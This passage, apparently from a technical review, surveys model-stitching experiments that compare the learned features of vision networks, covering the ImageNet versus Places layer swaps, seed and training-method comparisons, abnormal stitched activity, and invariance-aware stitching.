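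When the networks are joined at the layer that feeds the classifier, a small penalty is not evidence about B's features, because B contributes only its final weights $W$. The joined network's scores are $WMh$ plus fixed offsets, where $h$ is A's activity and $M$ is the connection. If no row of $W$ is a weighted sum of the others, then for any linear classifier $P$ there is an $M$ with $WM = P$. Stitching at this depth is therefore equivalent to training a linear probe on A.

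A large penalty is also ambiguous, because training can settle on a poor connection. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) point out in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* that the measured accuracy is therefore only a lower bound on what the best connection could achieve. They got the most stable results by starting training from the connection that best reproduces B's own activity.

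### Exchanging layers between ImageNet and Places

Lenc and Vedaldi took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and replaced its lower layers with those of three other networks of similar design, in turn. One was trained on ImageNet, one on the scene photographs of Places, and one on both. For each network, Lenc and Vedaldi used ImageNet pictures to train the connection between the borrowed layers and AlexNet's upper layers. The unmodified AlexNet had an error of 43%.

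| Joined after convolutional layer | Lower layers from ImageNet | Lower layers from Places | Lower layers from both | Extra error, Places over ImageNet (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% | 0 |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% | 1 |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% | 4 |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% | 8 |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% | 15 |

The ImageNet column is a control, like the selffer networks, because accuracy drops somewhat even when the task stays the same. The extra error in the last column is therefore a better estimate of how specific the Places features are. It is close to zero in the first two layers and then grows steadily.

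In the 2014 experiment, specificity became the main cause of lost accuracy only at layer six, but here it is already noticeable at layer three. This may be partly because Places and ImageNet probably differ more than two random halves of ImageNet do. But B's upper layers also couldn't adapt here, so the earlier effect supports the suspicion that retraining the upper layers in the 2014 experiment made the change from general to specific features seem to happen later than it did. The comparison isn't exact, because the donor networks differed slightly in structure and the table has only one result for each join.

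The network trained on both collections did almost as well as the one trained on ImageNet alone, even at layer five. So a late layer can work for two tasks if the network is trained on both, as Dobs and colleagues found for faces and objects.

Lenc and Vedaldi also used a trained connection to repair AlexNet's activity for pictures turned upside down. They rearranged the positions in one layer to undo the flip, and the connection then adjusted the channels. Without repair, the error was 75%. Repairing the first layer brought it back to 43%, but repairing the fifth brought it only to 51%. Late layers are thus somewhat specific to upright pictures as well as to the categories.

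### Networks trained on the same task

Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds, using several network designs. Joining the two networks in a pair at any depth added at most 3 percentage points of error. Networks trained on non-overlapping sets of pictures gave similar results.

Csiszárik and colleagues found the same for three convolutional designs. The largest loss of accuracy came from joining networks after the first convolutional layer of ResNet-20, where the joined network kept 80% of B's accuracy. This is surprising because similarity scores are usually highest near the input. The loss may be larger there because a small mismatch passes through every later layer.

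Changing the training method made little difference either. Bansal and colleagues joined the lower layers of ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without labels (using SimCLR, SwAV or DINO) to the upper layers of a network trained with labels. This added at most 5 points of error at any depth. On CIFAR-10, they compared a ResNet-18 trained using SimCLR with one trained with labels. CKA between the two ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but joining them added at most 3 points of error, about the same as joining two networks trained with labels from different seeds. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the two networks differ mainly in directions that don't affect classification.

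A control experiment joined an untrained lower half to a trained upper half, to check that the connection wasn't doing the task by itself. Performance dropped sharply when the halves were joined at the deeper layers, as expected, but only slightly at the first few. A small drop near the input is therefore weak evidence that two trained networks have learned the same early features, because random features would do nearly as well.

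Later layers depended more on the labels than earlier ones did. Bansal and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with less informative labels, either reducing the ten categories to "object" and "animal" or making some or all of the labels random. They joined layers from these networks to the upper layers of a network trained with the original labels. Layers from the first half worked as well as that network's own, except when all the labels were random, but layers from the second half did not. A layer that only has to separate animals from objects can discard the difference between cats and dogs, and the connection between the networks cannot restore it.

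The number of training pictures mattered most for the middle layers. When the lower network had trained on fewer pictures, joining at the first few layers barely reduced accuracy, but accuracy dropped quickly at middle depths. Bansal and colleagues also trained the first three and last three layers on only 5,000 pictures, froze them, and trained the rest on the full set. The resulting network's accuracy was within 2 points of an ordinary network's.

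### Activity that B would never produce

These experiments joined each layer to its counterpart. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined every layer to every other in 16 small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The joined network worked well when the output of a late layer of network A was fed into almost any earlier part of network B, but not when the output of an early layer of A was fed into a late part of B. The researchers had expected each layer of A to fit only one or two layers of B.

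A small penalty may not mean that two layers have similar features, since the penalty is also small when A's last block is connected to B's first. A simpler explanation is that A's late layers have already separated the ten categories, so the connection only has to turn each category into some pattern that B labels correctly. Hernandez and colleagues suspected something like this and called it "hacking". They tested it by measuring how far the connection's output was from B's normal activity. The distance was usually larger than for a connection trained to imitate B, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

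Balogh and Jelasity provided stronger evidence in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained detectors to distinguish a layer's normal activity from its response to unrelated pictures, then applied them to joined networks. Most connections produced activity that the detectors could tell apart from normal activity, often perfectly, although the joined networks remained accurate. The exceptions were early layers joined to their counterparts or to themselves. Near the top of ResNet-18, even connections between corresponding layers produced abnormal activity.

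They also repeated the layer-matching check from Kornblith and colleagues and added an easier version, in which a layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer of its own network. Stitching failed the easier check in more than a third of cases in ResNet-18 and three-quarters in a small vision transformer. These failures are less damaging than they sound, because when nearly all the joined networks are about as accurate as B, tiny differences in accuracy decide which pair ranks first. The abnormal activity is a more serious problem, because the flat penalty curve in the late layers may reflect the connection's training as much as the layers themselves.

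Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, which trains the connection to reproduce B's activity without using any labels:

$$\min_{M,b}\; \mathbb{E}_x \big\| M A_{\le\ell}(x) + b - B_{\le\ell}(x) \big\|.$$

This is close to the linear regression measure, but it also runs the result through B's upper layers to see whether the remaining errors matter. It passed the easier check every time. Between ResNet-18s with different seeds, it picked the corresponding layer in 66% of cases when judged by accuracy, compared with 35% for connections trained on labels.

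However, direct matching can be too strict, because it puts the most weight on reproducing the directions in which B's activity varies most, whether or not B's upper layers depend on them. Csiszárik and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed at several layers of ResNet-20 under direct matching, although connections trained on labels worked nearly perfectly at most of those layers.

### Networks that rely on different cues

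Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether stitching can detect when two networks have learned different things. They trained one network to recognise grey handwritten digits and another to recognise ten plain colours. They then joined the lower layers of the colour network to the upper layers of the digit network and trained the connection to assign each colour to a digit. The joined network was 100% accurate at every depth, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on digits. The colour pictures contained no shapes, so no information about digits could have passed through the connection.

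They also replaced the lower network with random numbers. For each category, they chose a random point and scattered examples around it, then trained a connection from these clusters to the upper layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In another test, they joined a network trained on ImageNet to one trained to recognise ten birds from spectrograms of their songs. The joined network's task was to sort photographs from ten ImageNet categories.

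| Joined before | Random clusters into the ImageNet network | ImageNet network into the birdsong network |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 4.8% | 15.4% |
| Block 2 | 4.1% | 19.0% |
| Block 3 | 96.6% | 25.0% |
| Block 4 | 100% | 46.2% |
| Block 5 | 100% | 75.6% |
| Classifier | 100% | 88.4% |

The birdsong network was 78.0% accurate on its own task, so by the usual standard the two networks are compatible just below the classifier. Smith and colleagues argue that stitching succeeds when A's activity forms well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters represent. Accuracy fell when they scattered the random examples more widely.

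Accuracy rises with depth in both columns, whereas it fell with depth when Lenc and Vedaldi put Places layers under AlexNet. The choice of test task explains the difference. The birdsong experiment tested A on categories it had learned, which its late layers separate well, while Lenc and Vedaldi tested the Places network on categories it had never learned. In late layers, then, accuracy depends mostly on how well A separates the test categories and very little on B's features.

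The Places result is still good evidence that late features are specific to their task. A trained connection can make two networks look more compatible than they are, so it could only have reduced the loss. The ImageNet control also shows that poor training of the connection wasn't the main cause. The evidence that networks trained with and without labels have nearly the same late features is much weaker, because both kinds of network separate the categories well enough that a trained connection could join them even if those features differed.

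Smith and colleagues also doubt that a negative penalty shows A's layers to be better than B's. Bansal and colleagues had made that inference when lower layers trained on more pictures improved a network. But Smith and colleagues found pairs of networks in which each one's lower layers improved the other, and even a network joined to itself became more accurate.

Random clusters fail in the early blocks, which shows that a connection can't turn every input into something useful for B. But Smith and colleagues did not tune the training, and they think random clusters might work there too if the connection trained for longer.

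### Testing with pictures that A can't tell apart

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) proposed a way to detect when networks use different cues. For each training picture $x$, they start from random pixels and adjust them over 200 steps to find a picture $x'$ that A represents almost identically at the joining layer, so that

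$$\frac{\|A_{\le\ell}(x') - A_{\le\ell}(x)\|}{\|A_{\le\ell}(x)\|}$$

is as small as possible. They show $x'$ to both networks and train the connection to make the joined network respond as B does. Then they test it on ordinary pictures.

Suppose A recognises cats by a few coloured pixels added to every cat picture, while B recognises them by their shape. The altered picture $x'$ might contain the coloured pixels and otherwise only noise. A classifies it as a cat, but B doesn't, so the connection learns to turn A's activity for cats into B's activity for noise. The joined network then fails on real cats. If B ignored the same details as A, it would respond to $x'$ as it does to $x$, and the connection would work.

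The method requires B's response as the target. If the targets were true labels, replacing $x$ with $x'$ should change almost nothing, because A responds to both in nearly the same way. Athanasiadis and colleagues confirmed this for their altered pictures.

Researchers joined the lower layers of four networks to the upper layers of B, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The four were B itself, a network trained from a different seed, one trained using SimCLR, and one trained on pictures with coloured pixels that gave away the category. They then measured how closely each joined network's probabilities agreed with B's. In ordinary stitching, all four agreed well with B in the deep layers, including the network that relied on coloured pixels. With the altered pictures, agreement for that network soon fell to chance. It fell more gradually for the SimCLR network, and more gradually still for the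 network trained from a different seed.

Another of their experiments shows that the connection itself can learn. They trained connections on pictures with coloured pixels that neither network had seen before. Ordinary connections learned to use the pixels, even with direct matching, but connections trained on the altered pictures mostly did not.

This is a good reply to Smith and colleagues, but the test is demanding. The altered pictures start as noise, and two networks can respond differently to noise-like pictures but similarly to photographs. Deeper layers also discard more detail, so the altered pictures can differ more from the originals, which gives B more room to respond differently. The method also isn't fully reliable in large transformers. In ViT-Base, when the target was B's output probabilities, joining a network to itself did not give close agreement, even though a connection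 that changes nothing would have given perfect agreement.

### When stitching and similarity measures disagree

For networks that differ only in their random seed, similarity usually falls with depth, yet stitching them together lowers accuracy only slightly at every depth. Both results can be correct because, as Mehrer and colleagues found, the networks' representations of categories match better than their representations of individual pictures, and a connection trained on labels needs only the category information.

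Low similarity with a small penalty therefore suggests that the layers differ in ways the labels don't test. It could also mean that the connection is sending B abnormal activity, and ordinary stitching can't distinguish these explanations. Csiszárik and colleagues showed that the connection alone can lower similarity. They joined a ResNet to itself and trained the connection to reduce CKA without losing accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 while accuracy hardly changed. Ordinary joins between ResNets with different seeds had an average CKA of 0.92.

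High similarity with a large penalty would mean that B depends on directions that contribute little to the similarity score, or that training failed to find a good connection. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the kind of quantity CKA measures, can bound the error after stitching. Close enough alignment should therefore rule out a large penalty, but a small penalty doesn't imply high CKA, because the bound doesn't work in reverse.

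For networks trained from different seeds, the curve for the altered pictures falls with depth, much as the similarity measures do. This fits the lower agreement that Kapoor and colleagues found in deep layers on unfamiliar pictures. The small penalties in ordinary stitching may therefore hold mainly for pictures like those the networks trained on. Researchers could check this by training a connection on ordinary photographs and testing the joined network on sketches or silhouettes. If its accuracy fell further than that of either original network, the difference between the original networks' deep layers would affect performance on the task as well as the similarity score.
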